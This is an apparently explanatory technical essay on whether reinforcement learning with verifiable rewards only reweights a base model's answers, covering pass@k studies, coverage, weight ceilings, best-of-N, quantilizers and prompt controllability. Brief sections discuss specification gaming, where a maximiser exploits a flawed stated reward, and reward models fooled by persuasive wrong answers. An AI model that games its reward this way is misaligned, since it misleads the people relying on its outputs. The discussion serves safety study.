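| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
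| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Hard graph colouring fits the reweighting account well. After training, the model almost always finds solutions that the base model found only occasionally, and the base model catches up with enough attempts. The dice puzzles look similar, although the base model needed thousands of attempts. In leg counting, by contrast, the trained model solved 30% of the questions within two attempts and none of the others in the next 1,022, while the base model continued to solve new ones.

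### Exact tilting cannot lose a question

A corollary in the revised paper makes these losses informative. With rewards of 0 and 1, tilting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor,

e^β / (1 − c + e^β · c)

which is never below one. The chance of success on a single attempt therefore cannot fall. Neither can pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, for any k. Exact tilting could explain ProRL's gains but not its excess of losses.

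The July version had argued the opposite, that tilting always makes the distribution less varied and eventually causes the model to lose correct answers. The revised paper gives a counterexample. If the base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and a correct one with probability 0.1, a tilt with e^β = 9 makes both equally likely, so the distribution becomes more varied.

Part of the loss may come from how researchers test the models. Wu and colleagues sampled with top-p set to 0.95 and at temperature 0.6, which sharpens each next-token distribution. The corollary applies to direct sampling, without either adjustment. Lucky guesses may also explain part of the loss. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 99.97% chance of getting any given question right at least once in 8,192 attempts. A trained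 model that stopped guessing would then appear to have lost the ability to solve questions whose answers the base model had only guessed. Guessing is a less likely explanation for tasks whose answers are harder to hit by chance.

In a weaker sense, RLVR is always reweighting. If both models give every finite text a positive probability, the ratio π(y)/q(y) is finite for every text, and multiplying the base model's probabilities by these ratios gives the trained model's. But such weights exist between any two softmax models with the same vocabulary, even if the second was trained from scratch on different data. The fourth premise is therefore true of RLVR in this sense, but it doesn't rule out any result of training. The claim that the weights depend only on the reward is more useful, but the lost questions are evidence against it.

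### How an update reaches answers nobody sampled

The main objection to treating RLVR as reweighting is that a network uses the same parameters for every question. An update based on one answer changes the probabilities of many others, including answers to questions outside the training set.

Suppose a model can approach problems by method M or another method, and it chooses M 1% of the time. RLVR on question A, which M solves half the time, raises the model's use of M to 90%. The same parameters control the choice of method on two questions outside the training set, B and C. Only M can solve B, and it works 10% of the time. Only the other method can solve C, and it works 1% of the time.

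| Question | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 100 attempts, before | 100 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in training) | 0.5% | 45% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| B (not in training) | 0.1% | 9% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| C (not in training) | 0.99% | 0.1% | 63% | 9.5% |

Reweighting the answers to question A would leave the rows for B and C unchanged. With shared parameters, the same update makes the model much better at B and much worse at C, even though the model never sampled an answer to either. This can produce both the gains and the losses that Wu and colleagues counted.

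*KARL* (2026) provides evidence that gains spread in this way. It describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching through documents. Before training, the developers removed every question that the model always or never solved, but the trained model still improved on questions from these groups. After three rounds of training, its best result from two attempts was better on average than the base model's best from 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could not have found those answers, but the improvement on questions left out of training shows that the effect was not confined to the sampled answers.

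Parameters also interact within a single choice of token. Peng and colleagues call one such interaction the squeeze effect. Suppose a model chooses between five tokens, samples B, and ends up with a wrong answer. The algorithm then lowers B's probability. Reweighting would share the freed probability among the other tokens in proportion, so all of them would rise by the same factor. A gradient step on the logits raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, which favours the leader:

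| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Reweighting that lowers B | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| One gradient step against B | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.008 |

The last row uses a step size of 1. The gradient step lowers the probabilities of C, D and E as well as B, although the model did not sample C, D or E. If D is the first token of a rare correct solution, penalizing a different, wrong answer makes that solution rarer.

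Rewarding correct answers can also narrow the range of tokens a model chooses, because the model samples its most likely token most often and that token therefore receives most of the reinforcement. Once a token has a probability of 99.9% at some point in a solution, there is only a 9.5% chance that any of 100 attempts will choose a different one there. Peng and colleagues tracked the most likely candidates during training and found that probability concentrated on the top one, as predicted.

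### Do trained models solve new problems?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the paper that framed this debate, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR at many values of k. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models often caught up or overtook them when k was large. The six training algorithms they tested performed similarly. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning in the trained models' answers was already present in the base models' output, and that the range of problems the models could solve often shrank as training continued.

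They found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, could extend this range. Distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. These can include answers that the model would practically never sample, whereas RLVR can use such an answer only once the model samples it. Wu and colleagues also compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning.

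*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the model that Wu and colleagues tested, reached a different conclusion. By Wu and colleagues' account, it argued that earlier studies had concentrated on mathematics, where base models may already be overtrained, and it reported large gains at high k on Reasoning Gym tasks that were difficult for the base model. (Lu and Choi co-wrote both papers.) ProRL's training also periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model. In the ideal case, each new tilt then starts from the result of the previous tilt, so the factors multiply. Four rounds that each favour correct answers by a factor of 10 together produce the factor of 10⁴ in the example above.

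Some of the strongest evidence for expansion comes from outside mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. When the original and trained models each had 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, 33 problems were solved only by the trained model and one only by the original, a difference too large to reasonably attribute to chance. The trained model solved 88.2% of the problems within eight attempts, while the original solved 85.7% within 256. The gap between the models narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve, and more attempts might narrow it further.

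Other reported gains are smaller. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), models could search for information before answering. On one group of questions, reinforcement learning raised the number solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 (five gained, one lost), while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 73. On MATH-500, which was unlike the training questions, reinforcement learning made no difference. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a different objective solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved. This comparison covers only what each model can solve with a large but finite amount of computing.

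Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reports evidence against expansion from 20 released models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. He splits each change in first-attempt accuracy on physics and mathematics into three parts:

- Finishing, which means reaching an answer before running out of tokens.
- Reliability, which means being right more often on problems that both models finish.
- Reach, which is the number of problems that only the trained model solves in eight attempts, minus the number that only the base model does.

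Most of the improvement came from finishing more answers and solving problems more reliably. Giving the base model more tokens closed most of the gap in finishing, and the trained models rarely had a net gain in reach. Yang also looked at 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In a random sample of human-confirmed reasoning steps that seemed new, nine out of ten also appeared among the base model's samples.

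All these studies are limited by the number of samples they draw. A base model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. If researchers retest a model only on the problems it failed, it will solve some of them even without training. Selecting problems that a model solved can likewise overstate its accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looks at eight problems selected because one procedure had solved each of them at least once in 16 attempts, while the base model and the trained model had not. The procedure's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% in the original samples but 3.6% in 256 samples per problem. The paper therefore does not count them as evidence of new ability.

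*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, though the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. Chance could account for some of those gains, but it is less likely to explain a second result. When the researchers restricted updates to problems in the group with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two whole test sets. Restricting updates to problems that the model solved more often could lower pass@256, and the decline tended to grow with the success rate. Rare successes thus seem to extend the range of problems the model can solve, while repeated training on easy problems narrows it.

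*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the conflicting results. It finds that a network's internal features change little during RLVR and that its behaviour stays close to a linear adjustment of the base model. Training mostly improves performance on easy problems. The network can also make progress on hard problems, but it then forgets how to solve some easy ones. It forgets less on tasks unlike the training data, so pass@k can rise there. In heavily trained areas, forgetting hides the progress. The results may also depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both its first-attempt accuracy and its pass@32, but when applied after supervised fine-tuning, it mainly sharpened the model's existing behaviour.

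Researchers also interpret the same kind of measurement in opposite ways. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that RLVR raised first-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the increase in pass@256 as proof that the base model already had the knowledge, while others would call it an expansion. The increase proves neither, because exact tilting also raises pass@256 when the correct answers start with a small probability.

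Perplexity is similarly ambiguous. It measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged per token. On OlympiadBench questions that only ProRL solved, its solutions had a perplexity of 1.52 under the base model and 1.32 under ProRL itself. The July version of *The Invisible Leash* called this gap modest and interpreted the solutions as rare outputs of the base model. But over 1,000 tokens, the gap makes a solution about 10⁶¹ times less likely under the base model than under ProRL. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* interprets high perplexity under the base model as a sign of new ability, but a change of wording can also make a text much less likely without changing its mathematics. On questions that only the base model solved, its solutions had a perplexity of 1.30 under the base model and 1.50 under ProRL, a gap of about the same size in the other direction.

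### Building new skills from old ones

Combining steps learned on short problems could take a model well beyond the answers it sampled in training. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability 0.1. It solves a two-step problem once in 100 attempts and a five-step problem once in 100,000, so RLVR can easily find correct answers only to the short problems. Suppose training on those raises the success rate per step to 0.9. If the same parameters handle longer problems and the skill carries over to them, the model will solve 59% of five-step problems at the first attempt, even if it sampled no answers to five-step problems in training.

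Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested this with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and produce tree shapes absent from its training. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and trees that were deep on the right remained difficult. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems, where the second problem uses the first one's answer, also improved results on chains of three.

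A model usually has to learn the basic skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) taught a small Llama model the basic skills separately by supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model scored 36.93% on the paper's zero-shot test, compared with 10.46% for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning directly on combined problems. The paper attributes the lower score to memorised patterns.

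Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. One model's supervised training included a few problems with two linked parts, and reinforcement learning extended its skill to chains of three to five. A second model had learned the same operations but had seen no linked problems, and it did not improve at all with reinforcement learning on the longer chains. The paper notes a tension with an earlier experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine existing skills. The second model may have failed because a model without any linked examples almost never completes a chain correctly, so it earns no reward to learn from.

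Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out when such training succeeds in a simplified model. The model has a fixed set of operations and must learn which one to choose at each step, while the checker sees only the final answer. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

(chance of a correct final answer if the model chooses this operation) / (chance if it does not)

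Training makes the operation more likely when the ratio is above one and less likely when it is below one. Suppose the right first step leads to a correct answer 5% of the time because the model usually fails at the next step, while a crude shortcut succeeds 20% of the time. The ratio is 0.25, so training suppresses the right step. If the model were better at the next step, and the right first step led to a correct answer 60% of the time, the ratio would be 3 and training would reinforce that step.

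When the correct operations have a sufficient advantage, the number of training rounds needed grows with the square of the number of steps. Without that advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on the wrong sequence. The base model's skills can therefore determine what a model learns from RLVR, even when the correct solution has a positive probability from the start.

### What pretraining has to supply

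*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a general account of this dependence. It shows that coverage, the probability the pretrained model puts on high-quality answers, is both necessary and sufficient for further training and best-of-N selection to succeed. Pretraining usually minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the text, but cross-entropy can be a poor guide to coverage.

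Suppose two models are given 100 questions, each of which has a single good answer. Model X gives that answer a probability of 0.5 on half the questions and 0.0002 on the rest. Model Y gives it a probability of 0.01 on every question.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the good answers | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Correct at the first attempt | 25% | 1% |
| Solved within 1,000 attempts | 59% | over 99.9% |
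| Groups of 16 with a good answer, on X's hard questions | 0.3% | 15% |

The two models have the same cross-entropy. Model X does far better on a first attempt, but model Y gives correct answers some probability on every question, which reinforcement learning can then increase. *The Coverage Principle* nevertheless finds that ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage generalises to new data faster than cross-entropy does. It proposes choosing among saved versions of a model by their coverage, and describes other changes to training and decoding that provably improve coverage.

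*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the idea by rewarding models only when they produced a particular quotation. The researchers used 10,000 samples to measure each model's starting probability of producing it. Models that already produced the quotation occasionally could learn to produce it reliably, while those that did not failed completely. Pretraining data also affect which behaviour reinforcement learning amplifies. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the same reinforcement learning strengthened different patterns when researchers varied the mixture of pretraining data.

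Training can start with coverage of only some of the questions. In the five-step example, the base model had enough coverage of two-step problems, and training on those created coverage of the longer ones. This is one reason to train on problems in order of difficulty, which *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* recommends for getting past the base model's limits. If the skill does not carry over from one level to the next, training again reaches questions for which the model never samples a correct answer.

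### Keeping rare answers available

RLVR can also lose coverage that the base model had. Peng and colleagues try to prevent this with a method called CaSP, which changes how tokens are rewarded and penalised at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. When an answer is correct, CaSP shares part of the reward among the few most likely tokens instead of giving it all to the chosen one. When an answer is wrong, it strengthens the penalty only if the chosen token was the most likely one, since penalising a less likely token would shift more probability to the most likely one.

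They illustrate this with a game in which six sequences of three moves earn a reward. GRPO learned to play only one of them. Adding a bonus for varied choices recovered all six but also encouraged useless moves, and accuracy dropped to 48%. CaSP kept all six with 100% accuracy.

On six sets of mathematics problems, CaSP improved on the base models both at the first attempt and at large k:

| Base model | Gain on one attempt | Gain at large k |
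|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.6 points | 4.1 points (k = 256) |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.8 points | 1.9 points (k = 256) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.6 points | 0.6 points (k = 128) |

The losses that Yue and colleagues observed are therefore not inevitable. However, the gains at large k are small, and CaSP can only protect tokens that already rank near the top, so it does not directly help a solution that depends on a low-ranked token.

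*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting whole questions instead. It finds that most of the damage occurs on questions the base model solves only occasionally, because a few samples don't reliably show which answers are worth keeping. Its method identifies these questions by sampling the base model in advance, then keeps the trained model close to the base model on them. This preserves the rare correct answers without making them more common, whereas in the experiments in *Understanding Diversity Collapse*, updates on rarely solved problems were the ones that extended the model's range.

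## Controllability: which distributions reweighting can reach

The controllability of a generative model under some intervention is the set of output distributions that the intervention can produce. If the weights can be any finite numbers, reweighting can produce every distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to the base model, and no others. But large weights take many samples to apply, so in practice the weights have a ceiling. Let W be the largest weight allowed, with the weights scaled to average one under the base model. Reweighting can then produce exactly the distributions p for which

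p(x) ≤ W · q(x) for every output x

Every reweighted distribution meets this condition, because its density is w(x)q(x) and w(x) is at most W. Conversely, if p meets the condition, then p(x)/q(x) never exceeds W and averages one under the base model, so it is an allowed weight. Rejection sampling with the bound W produces p exactly and keeps one draw in W on average.

For the valley weather model, W = 2 allows any climate with at most 60% showers and at most 40% heavy rain. The hillside town has heavy rain on half its days, so reaching its climate requires W to be at least 2.5. If the model gives snow probability zero, reweighting cannot reach the snowy mountain town's climate at any W.

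Adding up the condition over all the outputs in an event A gives

p(A) ≤ W · q(A)

so reweighting can multiply the probability of any event by at most W. Applying the same bound to the outputs outside A gives a lower limit, p(A) ≥ 1 − W(1 − q(A)). If 99.9% of a model's replies are polite and W is 10, at least 99% are still polite after reweighting.

Each of the methods in this table has such a ceiling:

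| Method | The weight never exceeds |
|---|---|
| Rejection sampling with bound M | M |
| Conditioning on an event of probability c | 1/c |
| Exponential tilting with rewards between 0 and R | e^(βR) |
| Best-of-N | N |
| Sampling-importance-resampling with T draws | T |

### One output from N draws

If q is the base model's distribution, best-of-N returns an output in a set A with probability at most N · q(A), as does any rule that picks one of N draws from q. With N = 64, an output with base probability 10⁻⁶ is therefore returned with probability below 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, even if the reward ranks it above everything else.

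The ceiling for resampling follows from its density. The probability density that the first draw is x and that the procedure picks it is q(x) times the average of w(x)/(w(x) + w(x_2) + … + w(x_T)), where x_2 to x_T are the other draws. Any of the T draws could have been the one picked, so the output's density is

T · q(x) · E[w(x) / (w(x) + w(x_2) + … + w(x_T))]

The fraction is at most one, so the density is at most T·q(x). The formula in the online copy of Grover et al.'s paper omits the factor T, so its probabilities add up to 1/T instead of one.

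This ceiling applies even when the intended weights are much larger. If snow has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and a target probability of 10%, it needs a weight of 1,000. Resampling from 100 draws returns snow about 0.9% of the time, and resampling from 1,000 draws returns it about 5%.

The bound applies to each output separately. A service that answers ten million questions with best-of-64 could produce an output of base probability 10⁻⁶ up to 640 times, compared with about ten times for the base model.

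### A limit on the average weight is weaker

Limiting the KL divergence from the base model, as developers often do in reinforcement learning, does much less to keep rare events rare than limiting the largest weight. Since KL divergence averages log-weights, a few outputs can have very large weights without raising it much. The next table compares three limits, and any reweighting that meets the first also meets the other two.

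| Limit | Highest possible probability of an event that starts at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Largest weight at most 64 | 0.0064% |
| Average weight under the new distribution at most 64 | 0.8% |
| KL divergence at most ln 64, or 4.16 | 35% |

In the last row, the event's weight is about 350,000, but the other 65% of the new distribution has weights slightly below one, which keeps the average log-weight at 4.16. A trained model can therefore be close to its base model in KL divergence and still spend a third of its attempts producing something the base model produced once in a million.

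### Quantilizers

The event bound means that no reward can make a rare output common without a large W, and that no W helps if the output's base probability is zero. This constrains anyone who wants the output, but it also guarantees that the output stays rare unless W is large, which is useful to anyone who wants to avoid it.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule on this guarantee. Her quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market but not told to avoid crashing it. Suppose one in a million of the plans that human traders would choose causes a crash. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of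 those plans has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash with each decision, while a system that maximises profit might cause one every time.

Picking from the top 1% means W = 100, because the quantilizer gives those actions a weight of 100 and all others a weight of zero. Let c(x) be the cost of action x, which is unknown but never negative. Then

E_p[c] = E_q[w·c] ≤ W · E_q[c]

so the expected cost is at most 100 times that of acting like the base distribution.

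The quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility possible under its ceiling, because it puts as much weight as allowed on the best actions. In the valley model with W = 2, picking from the wettest half of days gives an average of 10.4 mm of rain, while best-of-two, which has the same ceiling, gives 8.8 mm. A rule that exceeds the ceiling for some action loses the guarantee, since all the hidden harm could come from that action.

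*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers hidden rewards that can be positive as well as negative. If they have no upper or lower limit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee; quantilizers have none. Suppose half of the base distribution's actions have a hidden value of 1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with W = 2 may keep only the bad half. Making both values larger in magnitude can make this result arbitrarily bad while the average stays zero. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not, either imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee, depending on how large the losses can be.

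Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In each, the stated reward differed from the true goal. The robot's stated reward was for leaning forward, for example, and a system trained to maximise it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true goal in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. However, Carey built the quantilizers by training networks on the highest-scoring demonstrations, which is refitting. The networks could therefore produce behaviour absent from those demonstrations, so the ceiling on the weights did not strictly hold.

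### When a bounded factor is not enough

A quantilizer's safety depends strongly on the choice of base distribution, as MIRI acknowledges in its summary. If 5% of a model's programs contain a security hole, W = 20 allows every selected program to contain one. The bound also helps little when the harm is very large. If an action that causes 10 billion dollars of damage has a base probability of one in a million, the expected damage is 10,000 dollars per decision, and W = 100 allows up to 1 million dollars.

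It also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the ceilings for individual actions multiply. An agent that takes 100 actions, with W = 2 for each, can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely as before. The bound on a harm that requires the whole sequence is then too loose to be useful. If each action's cost depends only on that action, this problem disappears, because each expected cost at most doubles, and so does their sum. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes independent costs to extend quantilizers to sequences of decisions, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

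Selection may also change the base distribution. A commenter on *When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same theory, considers teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Picking a teacher at random from those above a threshold works if only a limited number have inflated their scores. But if teachers know about the threshold, they may all teach to the test, and that limit no longer holds. Retraining a model on its selected outputs also changes the base distribution for the next round of selection.

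The post leaves open how many useful tasks meet the theory's conditions. The task must require performance only slightly better than a human's, and everything important must appear in either the stated reward or the demonstrations. The selection must not remove rare actions with very large hidden benefits.

### Best-of-N with an imperfect reward

Best-of-N usually ranks outputs with a trained reward model, which makes mistakes. Suppose 30% of a language model's answers are correct and score 1, 0.1% are wrong but so persuasive that they score 1.1, and the rest are wrong and score 0.

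| Draws N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers returned | 30% | 96% | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |

More draws help at first because the sample is more likely to contain a correct answer, but eventually they hurt because it is also more likely to contain the persuasive wrong one. The event bound keeps persuasive wrong answers below 1% when N = 10, but allows up to 100% when N is 1,000 or more.

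Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this trade-off in general. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's outputs, and let R be the largest possible reward. They compare best-of-N with a target distribution whose largest weight is W. Provided that N is at least W, the true reward falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

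R · exp(−N/W) + √(N · ε²)

Both terms follow from the ceilings above. Rejection sampling accepts each draw with probability 1/W, so N draws are all rejected with probability (1 − 1/W)^N, which is at most exp(−N/W). The first term measures this risk that N draws are too few to imitate the target. Best-of-N multiplies any output's probability by at most N, so it raises the average squared error to at most N times its original value. The second term is the square root of that upper limit. With ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.1 for N = 4, 0.4 for N = 64 and 1 for N = 400.

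The largest weight can be huge even when the average weight is modest. If we know only that the target's average weight, C, is small, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), even with the best choice of N. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C, which shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring the other factors, the shortfall at ε = 0.001 would be 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for an ideal method.

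Their alternative makes an output's weight rise in a straight line with its estimated reward r̂(x):

w(x) = max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/η)

The user chooses η, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average one over a batch of draws, then applies rejection sampling. With λ set exactly, no weight exceeds 1 + R/η, however many draws the user makes. Exponential tilting with strength 1/η can have weights up to e^(R/η). For R = 1 and η = 0.1, the two bounds are 11 and about 22,000. With a suitable η, the straight-line method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor.

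Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using the language model Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model for the smallest and largest of four reward models.

| Test | Small reward model: best-of-N | Small: straight-line weights | Large reward model: best-of-N | Large: straight-line weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
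| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −5.6 | −0.7 | +16.2 | +21.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Best-of-N with the small reward model made the answers worse on two of the three tests. Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues reported its results at the best η but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, which might have done better with fewer draws. They suggest the gap was small because answers on these tests are marked only right or wrong. The ideal target then conditions on a right answer, which gives every right answer the same weight. The largest and average weights are therefore equal, so best-of-N is close to optimal when N is well chosen.

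### Prompts and internal changes

These ceilings all assume a fixed base distribution q. A language model's output distribution depends on its prompt, so changing the prompt changes q. If a model answers an English question in French one time in a million, best-of-64 raises the probability of a French answer to at most 0.0064%. Adding "reply in French" to the prompt might raise it to 99% with a single draw.

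Prompting is a form of reweighting if we consider the model's distribution over whole documents. Starting from a prompt gives the same result as generating complete documents and keeping only those that begin with that prompt. This is conditioning, and it gives each kept document a weight of one divided by the prompt's probability, so a prompt with probability 10⁻⁸⁰ gives a weight of 10⁸⁰. Rejection sampling could never apply such a weight, but the model can start from the prompt directly. A prompt therefore cannot produce a document to which the model gives probability zero, but it can make an extremely rare one common, so a low rate of harmful outputs under one prompt does not guarantee a low rate under another.

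Activation steering changes a network's activations as it runs, for example by adding a fixed vector to one layer. This changes the function that computes the next token's probabilities. If steering raises one token's logit by 10 and leaves the others unchanged, that token's odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and such factors multiply over many tokens. With a softmax, the ratio of new to old probabilities is still finite, but steering does not set an upper limit on it in advance.

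### Measuring what prompts can reach

Without a formula for what prompts can do, one has to test them. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, adapted definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They measure some property of the output, such as its length, and ask which values a user can obtain:

- The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting point, such as an opening message.
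- The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting point.
- The α-controllable set contains the values that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting points.

These sets contain measured values, not whole distributions like the sets above. A model can be fully controllable in this sense and still often give a user the wrong value.

To estimate a reachable set, Cheng and colleagues draw random inputs and record the results. They divide the possible values into n bins and ignore any bin that the random inputs hit with probability below a chosen cutoff, a. A bin above the cutoff escapes m trials with probability at most (1 − a)^m, so all such bins appear with probability at least 1 − δ if

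m ≥ log(δ/n) / log(1 − a)

and m is at least n. The controllable set is then the overlap of the reachable sets from k random starting points, where

k ≥ log(ε·δ′) / log(1 − α)

ε limits the error from wrongly included bins, and δ′ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ′ = 0.05, this takes 57 starting points. With ten bins, a = 0.05 and δ = 0.0005, each starting point takes 194 trials, or about 11,000 in total. The overall confidence is (1 − δ′)(1 − δ)^k, or 92%. Raising δ to 0.05 would reduce the confidence to about 5%, because the estimate has to succeed at all 57 starting points.

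In the main language test, three small models had to write a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. Another network scored each story, and the model received an automatic reply indicating whether the story was too formal or too informal. After five turns without examples, none could reach the whole range from 90% of starting points. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot when corrected, even though the reply included both the requested score and the actual one.

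Larger Qwen models reached more of the formality range, but their accuracy improved less. In the tests without examples, the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Other tasks were much easier, with Gemma3-4B almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and strings of a given length.

Image models did worse on tasks that sound simple. Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects of 80 different kinds on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, though its counts rose reliably with the number requested. The models controlled an object's position even less well, and they failed the test for colour saturation.

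A value missing from an estimated reachable set may still be possible, and a better prompt might produce it immediately. The method leaves out values that the random inputs produce too rarely, and Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees do not apply to other inputs, starting points or ways of measuring the output.

Selection can help when a model sometimes produces a value but doesn't produce it on request. If random requests produce the desired formality 5% of the time, sending 64 and keeping the closest story will produce it 96% of the time.
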